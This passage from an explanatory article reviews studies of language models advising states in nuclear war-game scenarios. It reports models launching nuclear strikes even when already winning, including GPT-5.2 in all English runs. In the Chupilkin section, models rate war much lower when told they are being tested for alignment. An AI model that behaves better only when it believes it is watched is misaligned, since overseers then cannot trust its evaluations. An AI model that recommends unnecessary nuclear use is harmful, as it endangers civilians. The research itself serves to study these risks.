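The models' answers varied widely with the country they were advising. Across all models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. These differences could reflect what people have written about the countries. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The differences could also reflect sound strategy,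 since a country with weak conventional forces has fewer alternatives. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell from their design whether the differences are biases.

Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It significantly increased the nuclear share for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Alarming language alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much in Payne's games.

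### Certainty, success and language

In most of these tests, winning and having more options went together. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) distinguished between a strike that would win and one that was needed to win. Nine models advised a country, Alpha, in the last of ten rounds of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without any risk of retaliation. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians. In the "dominant" version, Alpha held 55 percent of the resource to its opponent's 10 percent and would have won without a strike.

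| Share of English-language runs in which the model launched | Losing badly | Even | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other three models, from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, launched every time when they were already winning. Keeping their options open cannot explain this, since the game ended after that round whatever they did. Sonnet's stated reason for launching was that it removed all uncertainty. This resembles the bias toward certainty that Gallow found in agents with random desires, but anyone who cared only about winning and took the rules literally would do the same.

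GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in all 90 of these English runs, yet it was the most passive player in Payne's open-ended games. Touchent's game was in its final round and the opponent could not retaliate, which may explain much of the difference. But the model was clearly capable of nuclear attacks even when it was not facing imminent defeat.

The language the models reasoned in also mattered. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English version of the already-winning scenario and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English, up from 40 percent without that instruction, and 37 percent of the time when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, the model more often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths, which the prompt had left out.

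Newer models are also sensitive to wording. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war to change another government's policy. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, military and civilian casualties, and economic cost. The average answer was about 21. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7, with a drop for every model.

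The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but on only eight with it. For the other 12, civilian casualties mattered most. Models can apparently behave differently when told that someone is checking their values, so the low scores are weak evidence of how they would act in a real crisis. The experiment also doesn't measure how models weigh future options, because none of the five factors describes what a country could do after the war.

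Strategic writing may also shape the models' behavior, and it doesn't always lead them to escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay for the British defense think tank RUSI, describes simulations that gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. The scenarios included a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the conventional war, rather than when its survival was at stake, and their use usually stayed limited. Most of the simulated wars ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and decisive victories were rare.

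Payne argues that the Cold War setting of his game can't have determined the outcome, since the three models behaved so differently in it. This shows that the setting wasn't enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out the influence of strategic texts, because each model learned from its own mix of writing and then had its own further training.

### A language model is not an optimal policy

An optimal policy gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, unless two actions are tied. The models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that randomizes the models' output. But the amount varied greatly between models, and DeepSeek gave most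 of its nuclear answers on prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones.

Random variation can't explain the effect of reasoning in Japanese. The facts, the available moves and the instruction to win were the same in both languages, so a model with a fixed objective would have given the same answer in both. The objective that best describes a language model's behavior seems to depend on how someone asks the question.

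These experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems about optimal agents. A model that escalates might be making a mistake, and one that shows restraint might have a different goal from the one in its prompt. GPT-5.2's passivity could be a poor strategy for winning or a good strategy for a goal that was mostly to avoid escalation. Payne leans toward the second explanation, but his data are consistent with both.

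Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability results are more relevant, since they don't require perfect optimization and a few words of prompt can redirect a language model. Whether most prompts would lead the model to escalate depends on which prompts one counts, just as the earlier results depend on which goals one counts. The researchers in these studies chose only a handful of prompts.

Training could also make a model more like an optimizer. A model trained by trial and error to win Payne's game would probably learn to escalate, because escalation is how a player gains territory. That behavior would be evidence of how the game is scored, but very little evidence of whether the model valued having options.

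Chupilkin's method could directly test whether a planner seeks to keep its options open. Researchers could hold the chance of victory and the losses from war constant while varying how many settlements the winner could choose from and whether the country could wait and fight later at the same odds. A planner that sought options would favor the war that left more settlements open, but it would delay fighting whenever it would lose nothing by waiting.
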